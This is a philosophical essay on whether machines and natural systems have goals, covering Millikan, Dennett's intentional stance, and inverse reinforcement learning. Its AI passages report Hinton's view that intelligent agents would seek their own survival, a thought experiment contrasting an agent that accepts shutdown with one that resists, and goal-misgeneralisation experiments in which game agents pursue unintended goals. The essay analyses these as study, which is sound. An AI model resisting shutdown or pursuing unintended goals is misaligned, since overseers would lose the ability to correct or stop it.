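Some philosophers look for purposes in the basic properties of things. A lump of salt has the power to dissolve even if it never touches water. Many scholars think that Aristotle regarded every such power as directed at its own exercise. Tugby rejects Ernest Nagel's view that scientists could in principle do without talk of purposes, and grounds many cases of goal-directedness in powers. This view makes it less mysterious that the man at the dry tap can be directed at a drink he never gets, because a thing can have a power it never exercises.

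But a cloud has powers too, since its vapour can condense and its drops can fall. If having a power were enough for having a goal, the cloud would have the goal of raining. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) makes a similar objection to other theories of this kind. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, but it doesn't produce its electric field for the sake of repelling them, and there are no better or worse ways for it to do so. Kodaj thinks that saying the electron has a goal anyway would only stretch the meaning of the word.

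Tugby treats only some of the things that have powers as goal-directed systems, so he need not accept that the cloud has a goal by itself. The water cycle is a harder case for him, because he is willing to call it goal-directed and holds that a part has a function when it contributes to a system's goal. On that view, a cloud may have the function of raining, which would mean that the children who told Kelemen's puppet that it was "for rain" were right.

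Tugby also thinks a theory of functions should tell us when a thing is malfunctioning. Many clouds evaporate without raining, and nobody thinks they are faulty. The water cycle doesn't seem to be disrupted either, since the water stays in the air and keeps circulating. Tugby could say that the cycle has a more specific goal, but he would need to explain what it is and how the cycle could fail to reach it. Even then, he would not have to say that the cloud wants to rain, since he doesn't believe that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent.

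### Meanings and facts

The best arguments here support the claim about meaning. The examples of Anscombe's dog, Melden's driver and Davidson's climber suggest that we can't define wanting or acting without a word such as "trying" or "intending", but they don't prove it, since someone may yet find a definition that works. Melden's argument from Hume's principle doesn't show that either meanings or facts are irreducible, because it confuses things with their descriptions.

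Sehon argues for irreducible facts about purposes largely from the failure of causal definitions, but the example of checkmate shows that this failure doesn't establish such facts. Taylor's early view would have established them if physiologists had found behaviour that fitted a teleological law but no physical one. They have not, and his later reply didn't depend on such a discovery. Tugby's theory implies irreducible facts about purposes for anyone who already believes in the kind of powers he describes. But salt has powers too, so having them can't be what makes it true that the man wants something and the cloud doesn't.

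## Can a machine have a goal of its own, or only its maker's?

If powers don't separate the thirsty man from the cloud, some other natural fact might. On one theory, that fact is how a thing came to be the way it is. On another, it is how the thing keeps itself going. Both theories bear on the familiar complaint that a machine's goals aren't its own. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because a householder set the dial, so the goal seems to be hers. Philosophers call a goal derived if a system has it only because someone gave the system that use, and intrinsic if the system has it in its own right. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the distinction to Aristotle and Kant, who both thought that a knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, while an organism's own activity is directed at its growth and survival.

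### Doing something because it works

Larry Wright gave the historical theory its first influential form in the 1970s. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits an article that Wright published in 1973 with turning the whole debate about functions in a new direction. For behaviour, Wright's formula says that a system does B for the sake of G if two things are true:

1. B tends to bring about G.
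2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The man walks to the kitchen because walking there tends to get him a drink, and that explanation holds even if the tap turns out to be dry. The formula is hard to apply to people who tried to square the circle, because nothing they did tended to bring that about.

Rain tends to water the corn, but that tendency isn't why it falls, so the cloud fails the second condition. Condensation is harder to exclude. When vapour condenses, it gives off heat, which makes the air rise, and the rising air cools and condenses more vapour. Condensation in a growing cloud therefore continues partly because it tends to make the air rise. By Wright's formula, the vapour condenses for the sake of the updraught, which nobody believes.

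Ruth Millikan's version avoids this by requiring a history of copying. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes, roughly, two ways a thing can have a function F. It can be a copy of earlier things that did F, and exist because they did, or it can be the product of something whose own function is to get F done by making things like it. Hearts fall under the first case, since earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners leave descendants with hearts. A diseased heart has the same ancestry, so its function is still to pump, even if it can't.

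The second case covers new things. The philosophy blog post *Rethinking Biological Functions* objects that a newly invented gadget has a clear function even though no selection process has acted on it.

On Millikan's account, the gadget gets its function from its inventor's intentions, which have functions of their own. The post's other example, a new trait that helps bacteria survive, is harder for her to explain, because on her account the trait has no function until selection has spread it, although it seems useful from the start.

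Clouds function as producers of rain within the water cycle, but Millikan says they have no purpose. A new cloud isn't a copy of an earlier one, and it doesn't exist because earlier clouds were good at raining. Her theory therefore distinguishes the man from the cloud by a fact about the past, which scientists can investigate much as they can investigate whether two species share an ancestor.

The standard objection uses Swampman, a creature Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules of a dead tree rearrange into an exact copy of Davidson. The copy walks out, greets Davidson's friends and, we may add, goes to the tap for a drink. Millikan considers a similar double and accepts her theory's implication that nothing in its body has a function, not even its heart.

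She defends this by comparing the double to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. She means her definition to explain what functions are, as chemistry explains what water is, rather than to capture what people have in mind when they use the word. She gives the same reply to critics who point out that William Harvey knew the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin. She adds that in the actual world, everything as complex and apparently purposeful as the double does have the right kind of history.

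This is a fair defence of a theory of hearts, but it is less convincing for a theory of wants, because Swampman would pass every test Heyes and Dickinson could devise. If the tap water made him ill, for example, he would stop going to the tap. Anyone who says he doesn't want a drink has to explain what he lacks that could matter to him or to anyone predicting what he will do.

### Keeping oneself going

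On the second theory, Swampman's heart has a function from the moment he appears, because function depends on how a system is organised now. Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that the heart's function is to pump blood because doing so helps maintain the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body, which in turn maintain the heart. The organism dies if the heart stops, so the standard of success doesn't have to come from an outside observer.

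Barandiaran and Rama put clouds in the same class as rocks, tables and cars, which don't maintain themselves. This seems too hasty for a thundercloud, because they accept that a flow of energy maintains convection cells as simple structures, and a thundercloud contains such a cell. Warm air rises, sheds its water and draws in more moist air behind it. They can answer that an organism also makes its own parts and boundary. But the effect of rain on the cloud is a better reason to deny that the cloud is for raining. Falling rain drags cold air down with it, which in an ordinary thunderstorm cuts off the updraught and ends the storm, so raining would work against any goal the cloud had of its own.

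López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, explain why persistence isn't enough for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the standards that govern them have different sources, and the thermostat's come from a designer or user. If we credited a system with agency whenever an observer could name a state it tends to return to, we would overlook this difference.

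On this theory, today's AI agents have no goals of their own. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who helped develop the theory, said that a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a real body, whose parts depended on one another and could fail. A language model doesn't break down if it writes the wrong words. The software agent can begin a repair, change its approach when a test fails and stop when the tests pass. This looks much like the starting, adjusting and finishing that Barandiaran and Rama require of goal-directed behaviour, but the agent's success or failure doesn't affect whether its weights continue to exist.

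Di Paolo doesn't rule out an artificial system that wants things, though people sometimes summarise this view as saying that only living things want. He imagines a robot whose skills weaken without practice but which may overheat when it practises, so it has to balance the two risks. If asked to do a job, the robot might ask whether it could wait until tomorrow.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects a concern for survival to arise without such a body. He told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself sub-goals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources to make sure nobody stops her.

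Hinton and Di Paolo are partly talking about different things. Hinton's agent protects itself because doing so is useful, while Di Paolo's robot protects itself because it could not do anything else otherwise. An engineer could tell them apart by setting a task that the agent can finish only by switching itself off. Hinton's agent should switch itself off, and Di Paolo's robot should resist. *Desire homuncularism*, an essay on AI agency, points out that this difference matters for safety, because a system indifferent to its goals is easier to shut down than one with something at stake.

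However, many wants may not depend on self-maintenance. A hunger striker wants something enough to starve for it. Barandiaran and Rama think that a person also maintains a web of habits, each supporting others, and that goals can serve this way of living as well as the body. That may explain the hunger striker, who would rather die than become someone who gave in. But it also weakens the theory's case against machines having their own goals. If goals can serve a web of habits, it isn't obvious why those habits must belong to a living thing.

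### Borrowed goals

A simpler argument against machine goals depends on neither theory. When the software agent opens a file, searches it and runs a test, each step has a point only because a programmer asked for a repair. If the programmer wanted nothing, the sub-goals would be just operations on text. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* quotes Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson as saying that language models are "our tools, constructed to serve our interests and values" and perform no tasks of their own.

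Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, develops a similar idea using Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity. A saw must be made of something hard, such as iron, if it is to cut, though nothing about iron is directed at sawing. Similarly, an AI system given a long task will need certain means, such as computing power and time to finish. Fourie therefore expects AI systems to seek such means, but holds that the ends come from design, training and use. He also allows that some behaviour that looks like pursuit of these means may arise by accident, when training, users and surroundings interact in ways nobody planned.

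This argument explains where the sub-goals came from, but it doesn't follow that they belong to someone else. A child may take up the violin only because her parents insisted, and later want to play well more than they ever wanted her to. Nahas would say that the child is an agent and the machine isn't, and that only an agent can have a goal. But then the conclusion depends on the machine's lack of agency rather than on the fact that people set its task.

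Daniel Dennett developed this point in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) with a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can have yourself frozen in a capsule until then. The capsule needs power and protection for hundreds of years. If it stays in one place, its power supply may fail or someone may build a road through it, so you put it inside a large robot that can move around, find energy and avoid danger. Because you can't steer while you're asleep, the robot has to judge its situation, make plans and perhaps bargain with robots carrying other sleepers. Dennett allows that the robot may end up with projects that conflict with your purposes.

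Someone who thinks that artefacts have only derived goals must say that this robot's goals are all really the sleeper's. Dennett then cites Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's goals are derived because it exists to preserve the sleeper, then ours are derived too, because natural selection in effect built us to carry genes through the centuries.

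An important difference between the two cases is that the sleeper wants to reach the twenty-fifth century, whereas genes don't want anything, so we can't have borrowed our goals from theirs. A defender of intrinsic goals could say that this makes ours intrinsic, since nobody had them before we did. But it would be strange if the robot's goals became its own merely because its builder turned out to be a process with no purposes. The story shows that someone can't refuse to credit a machine with goals just because it was built to serve another's, though it doesn't prove that the robot wants anything.

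### Is training a kind of selection?

Dennett's comparison works better the more closely the making of an AI system resembles evolution. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that training and evolution select for different things. Evolution keeps organisms that survive and reproduce, so a drive to stay alive underlies whatever else they do, whereas training keeps whatever improves performance on the tasks that developers choose. A model can get better at those tasks without acquiring any interest in continuing to exist.

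In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders could favour docile dogs, whereas wolves competing without human supervision had to look after themselves. Developers, like breeders, can choose to keep the obedient systems. Boudry and Friederich were answering Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition among AI systems would favour selfish ones. They agree that systems could become dangerously selfish if they escaped human control and reproduced on their own.

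These are good reasons to doubt that training will instil a will to survive, although a model might still acquire one from imitating human writing or because surviving helped it with its tasks. They are weaker reasons to doubt that training gives a system goals at all, as domestication shows. Breeders selected sheepdogs for the shepherd's benefit, yet a good sheepdog wants to herd, and will try to herd children if there are no sheep.

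Millikan's theory doesn't require selection to resemble evolution. She includes learned behaviour among the things that have functions, and an animal that learns to press a lever doesn't leave offspring each time it presses. The theory requires that a way of behaving persist because of its earlier effects. Reinforcement learning seems to meet this condition, since a tendency that survives training does so because of what it did before. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey several theories of how inner states represent things, including those based on function, and argue that language models meet key conditions of these theories.

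So a trained system can have functions that nobody wrote into it. An experiment with a video game suggests that these functions can differ from the system's goals.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent saw only the screen, and its only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different computer-generated levels. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

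Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues later repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* (2023) and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that just moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the small difference to the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

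"The end of the level" is only one possible description of the agent's goal, since the agent might have been heading for the wall there. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "move right" fits its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The network also had a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The training algorithm used these estimates to adjust the agent's choices. The estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Neither the critic nor the part of the network that chose actions seems to have been tracking the coin.

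On Millikan's account, what the agent's running is for depends on why training preserved it. Running right was preserved because it led to the coin, and it would not have been rewarded if the coin had been elsewhere. Its function is therefore to get the coin, and the behaviour malfunctions when the agent runs past the coin. If we instead disturb the agent and see what it heads towards, we find that it is going right. Training history and present behaviour thus give different answers for the same agent in the same levels.

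History is ambiguous too. The running also survived because it led to 10 points, which always came with the coin in training. If the program had awarded points without a coin, the running would have survived just the same, which suggests that its function was to get points. The experimenters would say it was to get the coin. Biologists face a similar choice about whether a frog's snapping at flies is for catching flies or for catching food.

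The agent dodged monsters and jumped over pits to get further right, and anyone who wanted to predict its next move had to know this. Nobody gave it that target. On Di Paolo's view, moving right wasn't an intrinsic goal either, since the agent's existence didn't depend on it. So if moving right was a goal in even the thin sense, some goals are neither derived nor intrinsic. A defender of derived goals may reply that the agent's only goal was the coin, which its makers gave it, and that it pursued this goal badly, just as a broken can opener fails to open cans without having the goal of leaving them shut. But a broken can opener doesn't do something else skilfully, as the agent did.

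The overtrained rat is similar. Judged by what first reinforced it, the rat's pressing is for food, but the rat presses for pellets it won't eat. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with people, who generally care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected them for reproducing. In all these cases, the history explains why the behaviour exists but is a poor guide to what the animal or agent will pursue when circumstances change.

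The result depended heavily on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of them, the agent became much better at seeking the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. The points came from the coin in every version, so by Millikan's standard the behaviour had the same function throughout. The versions differed in whether the agent had ever met a training level in which running right was not enough to get the coin.

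Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the goal afterwards. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward, and their algorithm proposed two rewards that fitted the original training, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. A person picked the coin reward from a pair of pictures. After further practice on the new levels, the agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. Aligned AI, the company behind the work, keeps the algorithm private, and the extra practice makes the comparison with the first agent somewhat unfair. Still, one choice by a person was enough to decide between two goals that training on 100,000 levels had not distinguished.

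These results come from a simple game with small networks, so they can't tell us how often large language models acquire goals that nobody intended. But another game that Langosco and colleagues used bears directly on the claim that sub-goals mean nothing apart from people's aims. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys was always useful. The experimenters then supplied twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. The agent had learned to collect keys as a means to the experimenters' goal of opening chests, and it kept collecting them when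 extra keys no longer served that goal.

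## Is a want only a useful way of describing something?

The agent that collected useless keys behaved as if it wanted keys, and anyone who assumed it did would have predicted its moves well. But did it really want them? Daniel Dennett thought this kind of question was usually misplaced. When we take what he called the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because doing so lets us predict its behavior. If the predictions keep coming true, he thought, there is no deeper fact about wanting left to discover.

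### Betting on the winner

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduces the intentional stance with the example of a chess computer. An opponent can try to predict the computer's next move in three ways. She can trace the currents through its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance. She can read the program and work out what it will do if every part functions as designed, which he calls the design stance. Or she can take the intentional stance and expect the move that would be best for a player with the computer's goals and information. Only the last is practical against a good program. Dennett remarked that by 1971 the best programs were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design.

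Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour someone can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition doesn't require that the system really have them. A person playing against a computer will make the same prediction whether she speaks of the computer's desires or of its goal specifications.

The intentional stance also lets us predict how something will end without predicting how it will get there. Suppose a grandmaster plays a beginner. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that the stance can usually rule out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves. If the grandmaster has 30 legal moves each time, that leaves three, and over 40 moves she could choose in 3⁴⁰, or about 12 billion billion, ways. We have no idea which she will take, but we can safely bet that she will win. Someone working from physics alone has to get every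 move right before he can say who won.

Supposing that a cloud wants to rain does not help us predict where it will go. We would expect it to head for the mountains, where rising air would cool it, but it goes wherever the wind takes it. We could say instead that the cloud wants to go where the wind is going, but then we would have to know the wind's direction before we knew what the cloud wanted. Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* makes the same point about a lectern. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we already knew that.

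### Water that seeks the bottom

John Searle thought this approach confused really having mental states with merely behaving as if one had them, a distinction he drew in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom and cleverly picking the easiest route. If behaving as if one wanted something were enough for wanting it, Searle argued, everything in the universe would have a mind.

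Dennett's point about the lectern also applies to water running downhill. Gravity and the shape of the hill already tell us where the water will go, so we learn nothing more by supposing that it wants to get there. Supposing this can even mislead us. Something that wanted to reach the bottom and could choose its route would go around a hollow, but water runs into the hollow and stays there.

This deals with the water example, but Searle could say that it doesn't answer his main complaint. Whether a description is useful depends on who is using it, but the man in the kitchen wants a drink whether or not anybody is trying to predict him. Robert Nozick raised a similar objection. He imagined visitors from space who could calculate the movement of every particle in a human body. They would have no more use for ascribing wants to us than we have for ascribing them to the lectern, but, according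 to the objection, we would still want things.

In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett replies that the visitors would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in a company. They can predict exactly how her fingers will move on the keys. But she could have placed the same order by telephone, or in different words, with the same effect on the market, and their calculations would not group these cases together. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, a Spanish article on his realism, takes him to mean that some predictions can be made only from the higher stances.

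### A pattern in the dots

Dennett needs an account of when a pattern is real before he can say what the visitors miss. He prints a frame of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, then changes some of the dots at random. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a shorter message can convey the frame, Dennett says, it contains a real pattern, even if nobody has noticed it.

If nine of the dots are wrong, we can send a short description of the bars followed by a list of the exceptions. Picking out one dot in 900 takes ten bits, so the list takes 90 bits. If 225 dots are wrong, listing them one by one would take 2,250 bits, but a better code needs only about 730, so we still save something. If half of them are wrong, the bars are no longer there, and we can't expect any code to save anything.

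The same test works for things that move. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square of a grid is on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other square turns off or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Some groups of squares travel across it and others destroy them, and someone could in principle build a working computer out of such groups and have it play chess. An observer who realised this could predict the grid by asking what White's best move was, instead of working out the state of trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps.

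Every square on the grid is visible, so the player has no hidden ingredient that an ordinary pattern of squares lacks. But the observer could still be wrong in thinking it was playing chess, and she would find out when her predictions failed. Dennett calls his position mild realism. He contrasts the wants we see in each other with the patterns astrologers see in events, and observes that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology.

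Dennett also accepts the awkward consequence that sometimes no deeper fact makes one account of a person's beliefs and wants the true one. Suppose Brown and Jones use different accounts to predict what a woman called Ella will do. Each is usually right and dismisses his failures as noise. They might disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself, and one of them will turn out to be right, but the other may win the next disagreement. Dennett says there is no deeper fact when the wins show no pattern that either man could use to improve his account.

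He shows only that someone could be like Ella, not that any real person is. Because Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions, we could at least compare how often each is right. The problem would be worse if several accounts of what someone wants always made the same predictions.

### The man who hates water

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is always so. They were studying a method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries to work out what people want from what they do, usually so that it can help them get it. Behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how good she is at pursuing it. So they treat a policy π as the product of a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into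 a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including her mistakes. The computer has only π and must infer both p and R from it.

A man with a glass of water in front of him can drink it or leave it, and he always drinks it. At least three accounts fit this behavior.

| Account of the man | Reward for drinking | Reward for leaving it | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
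| He perfectly maximises his reward | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| He perfectly minimises the opposite reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| He wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Drinks whatever the rewards are |

The second man hates water and is so perverse that he always does what he hates. Giving him beer or locking the kitchen door would not help, because we could write three such accounts of whatever he did next. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the computer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation of his behaviour could help. Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner.

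Rival accounts of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them matters to anyone trying to help that person. Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's thoughts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. The comparison seems fair if the aim is only to predict what the person does. But suppose a robot is meant to help a man, and two accounts predict his behaviour equally well, one on which he likes water and one on which he hates it. If he likes it, handing him the glass is worth 1 to him and taking it away is worth −1. If he hates it, the values are reversed. A robot that guesses wrong does 2 worse than it could have done. One that tosses a coin does 1 worse on average whichever account is right, and no other way of choosing can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem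 showing that something similar holds in general: whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

The same method gives a cloud wants. Suppose its drops are either light enough for the rising air to hold up or too heavy, and that it can either rain or hold its water. It rains when the drops are heavy and holds when they are light. We now give it a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else:

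R(heavy, rain) = 1, R(heavy, hold) = 0

R(light, hold) = 1, R(light, rain) = 0

By this measure, the cloud is a perfect seeker of well-timed rain. Unlike the man, it earns the full reward at every moment and never makes a mistake. If someone objects that a rain-seeker shouldn't be rewarded for holding back, we can say instead that a cloud with light drops has no choice but to hold back, and that it rains whenever it can.

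Dennett would point out that we copied this reward function from the cloud's behaviour, so we can't learn anything about the cloud from it that we didn't put in. That seems right. But we could copy a reward function from the man's movements in the same way, and we would like to know why "he wants a drink" is a better account of him than "he wants to make exactly these movements".

### Why the shortest account doesn't win

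The obvious reason to say "he wants a drink" is that it is simpler than describing each action separately. Those four words cover the walk to the kitchen, the detour when the door is locked and the search for a bottle when the tap is dry. Scientists prefer simple theories when several fit the evidence, so perhaps we should choose descriptions of behaviour the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails, at least on the standard mathematical definition of simplicity. A thing's complexity, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Let (p, R) be the sensible account of the man, with his actual tastes and mistakes, and let (p′, R′) be any of the three odd accounts. The argument has three steps.

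1. Anyone who has a program for the sensible account can get the man's policy by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
2. Anyone who has a program for the policy can get an odd account by adding a few lines, such as "give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else". So K(p′, R′) is at most K(π) plus a small constant.
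3. Therefore K(p′, R′) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.

So the odd accounts are never much longer than the sensible one, and they may be much shorter. "He wants a drink" sounded simple because the listener already knows how people get drinks and what tends to distract them. A program would have to state all of this explicitly.

Armstrong and Mindermann believe the sensible account is much longer, because it has to separate a person's tastes from her errors. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state how much of each offer was due to liking chocolate and how much to the irrelevant number. They call the claim about length a conjecture and argue for it informally. But the case against using simplicity to choose between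 accounts doesn't depend on it. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra instructions, so describing the man as loving water is about as simple as describing him as hating it.

Choosing a different measure of simplicity doesn't avoid the problem. Complexity depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible account was a single character, but they would first have to know which account was sensible. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter version of Dennett's test, under which a system really has a pattern if a short program can faithfully interpret it as having that pattern. This should exclude many far-fetched readings, but it is less clear that it would exclude the odd accounts, since a short program can turn a policy into one of them.

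A better objection is that the shortest program for the man's policy might work by looking for ways to get him a drink. The odd account would then contain the search for a drink and merely give the result a strange label. In that case, looking at how the program works might be more useful than comparing lengths. An investigator can sometimes do this with a real system, by finding the part that evaluates outcomes and seeing what changes when she alters it. But the proof concerns what can be learned from behaviour, so it doesn't establish what she would find.

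### What we have to assume

People do agree that the man wants a drink. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond observation and simplicity, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and compare their result to David Hume's view that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

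The most common assumption in this field is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often. For two options a and b, with a number β for how reliably the person chooses well, the usual formula is:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β × (R(a) − R(b)))

Suppose a woman chooses cake over fruit nine times out of ten. Then β × (R(cake) − R(fruit)) must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If β is 1, cake is worth 2.2 more to her than fruit. If β is −1, it is worth 2.2 less, and she reliably chooses badly. We can't tell from her choices which is true, so we have to assume that β is positive.

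That assumption isn't enough, though hardly anyone would object to it. The woman may be trying to give up cake and regret every slice. The formula treats each lapse as more evidence that she prefers cake, so the more often she fails, the more confident we become that she is getting what she wants. To avoid this, we also need an assumption about mistakes, perhaps that a person's regrets usually show what she wants better than her habits do. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest starting from the fact that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

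Dennett had already built such assumptions into the intentional stance. He admitted in 1971 that we can't ascribe beliefs and desires separately, and said that we base these ascriptions on a creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and our trust that natural selection has designed it well. We assume that a thirsty animal isn't trying to dehydrate itself, because animals that did so would have died out. A language-model agent has no such history. Its engineers could assume instead that training has made it good at getting whatever the reward function rewarded, but someone who had assumed this about the coin-seeking agent would have been wrong.

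### Facts about whom?

If we can't ascribe wants without assumptions that no behaviour could confirm, are wants facts about the things we ascribe them to? In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) gives different answers for different uses of the word "goal".

Biologists and philosophers have long said that salmon returning to their natal stream, tadpoles turning into frogs and bodies keeping a steady temperature all have goals. Okasha doubts that these processes have much in common. We learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream by studying how a salamander regrows a limb. Perhaps we group such processes together only because they all give us the impression of having a goal, as moving triangles in a film do. He thinks a process's behaviour is usually compatible with many different goals, so goals can be objective only if the processes share some internal feature, most plausibly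 a state that represents the goal and helps bring it about.

Animals that act on beliefs and desires are a better case, and Okasha thinks some probably do. But he warns against relying on appearances. A *Portia* spider will take a long detour to reach its prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seems to have planned its route, but experiments showed that it follows a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its view. Someone who took the intentional stance towards the spider would have predicted its behaviour well in the wild and badly in the laboratory. Dennett can say that the experiments refuted this particular description, and that we should now take the design stance instead. But then a stance can work very well for years even though the description is wrong.

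Biologists also say, for example, that worker bees eat each other's eggs because they want the queen's offspring to live. Okasha doesn't believe the bee wants anything, but he thinks the metaphor captures a real pattern, in which an animal's traits usually all serve its survival and reproduction. The pattern is a real fact about an animal because it can fail to hold. A parasite called the liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Most of the ant's behaviour still helps it survive, but the climbing helps the fluke, so a biologist who treated the ant as a single agent with a single goal would misunderstand it. A description in terms of goals can therefore be useful, objective and testable without being literally true.

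Okasha suspects that Dennett is right that no sharp line separates real wants from as-if ones. He adds that if some creatures want things and others only behave in every respect as if they did, no experiment could tell them apart, because we have defined the second kind to pass every test.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a more realist view than this. He accepts that we should ask whether treating a system as an agent explains it well, but he takes a good explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much, without concluding that gravity is just a way of talking. On List's view, Searle could be right that the man's want is a fact about him while Dennett is right about how to find it.

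List's own test is whether we could explain a system without treating it as an agent. He holds that we can for a thermostat and a chess computer. A chess program has one next move for each arrangement of the pieces, so we could describe it as a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choices or goals. He thinks we have no practical alternative to treating something as an agent when it is a human being or an AI system too complex for us to explain in any other way.

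This test doesn't seem to separate the chess program from us. The rule List describes would cover more positions than anyone could write down. In practice we would have to state it as "make the move that scores highest", and he concedes in a footnote that this may bring the goal back in. Dennett used the same example to show that we can't do without goals. And if agency depends on whether other explanations are practically feasible, an unchanged AI system might stop counting as an agent when its engineers bought a faster computer. List can reply that only our evidence for its agency would have changed, but then we need to know what makes something an agent, apart from that evidence.

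He partly answers this when he discusses control. A person's intention to vote yes causes her to raise her arm if she wouldn't have raised it without the intention and would have raised it with the intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of her neurons fails the first condition, because she could have had the same intention with slightly different neurons firing, and would still have raised her arm. An investigator can check claims like these by changing the supposed goal and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. This is a good reason to think that some wants are more than convenient descriptions, since redescribing a cloud doesn't give anyone a new way to make it rain. But this doesn't settle whether a system seeks an outcome or perversely fails to avoid it.

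Some people who hope to build AI systems that learn human values go further and deny that any single function leads from a person's physical state to what she really wants. If we close the vents to the upper floor of a house, the thermostat will warm only the rooms below and won't try to open the vents. It is then unclear whether it wanted a warm house or only a warm ground floor. We can make our description more exact until it covers every case, but by then we are talking about voltages and could drop the word "want". They think the same is true of people. Someone who seemed to want fresh fruit will eat crisps when they are on offer. We can say that she wanted tasty food all along, but that description also fails if a drug makes her want only more of the drug. If we keep revising it, we end up describing her chemistry.

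Others reply that a person differs from a thermostat because she can ask herself what she wants and care about the answer. She might say that she wants to be healthy, that the crisps were a lapse and that the drug has damaged her. A description of her that left this out would fail to predict much of what she says and does. The sceptics answer that her account of herself is one more fallible model, and that she may have several that conflict. This seems true, but some models still predict better than others. If she says that the crisps were a lapse, and then pays someone to keep them out of the house, a description on which she wants to be healthy will predict her behaviour better than one on which she just wants crisps. But her behaviour can't show that her own account of what she wants should take priority over her impulse to eat them.

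## Can goal-directedness be measured?

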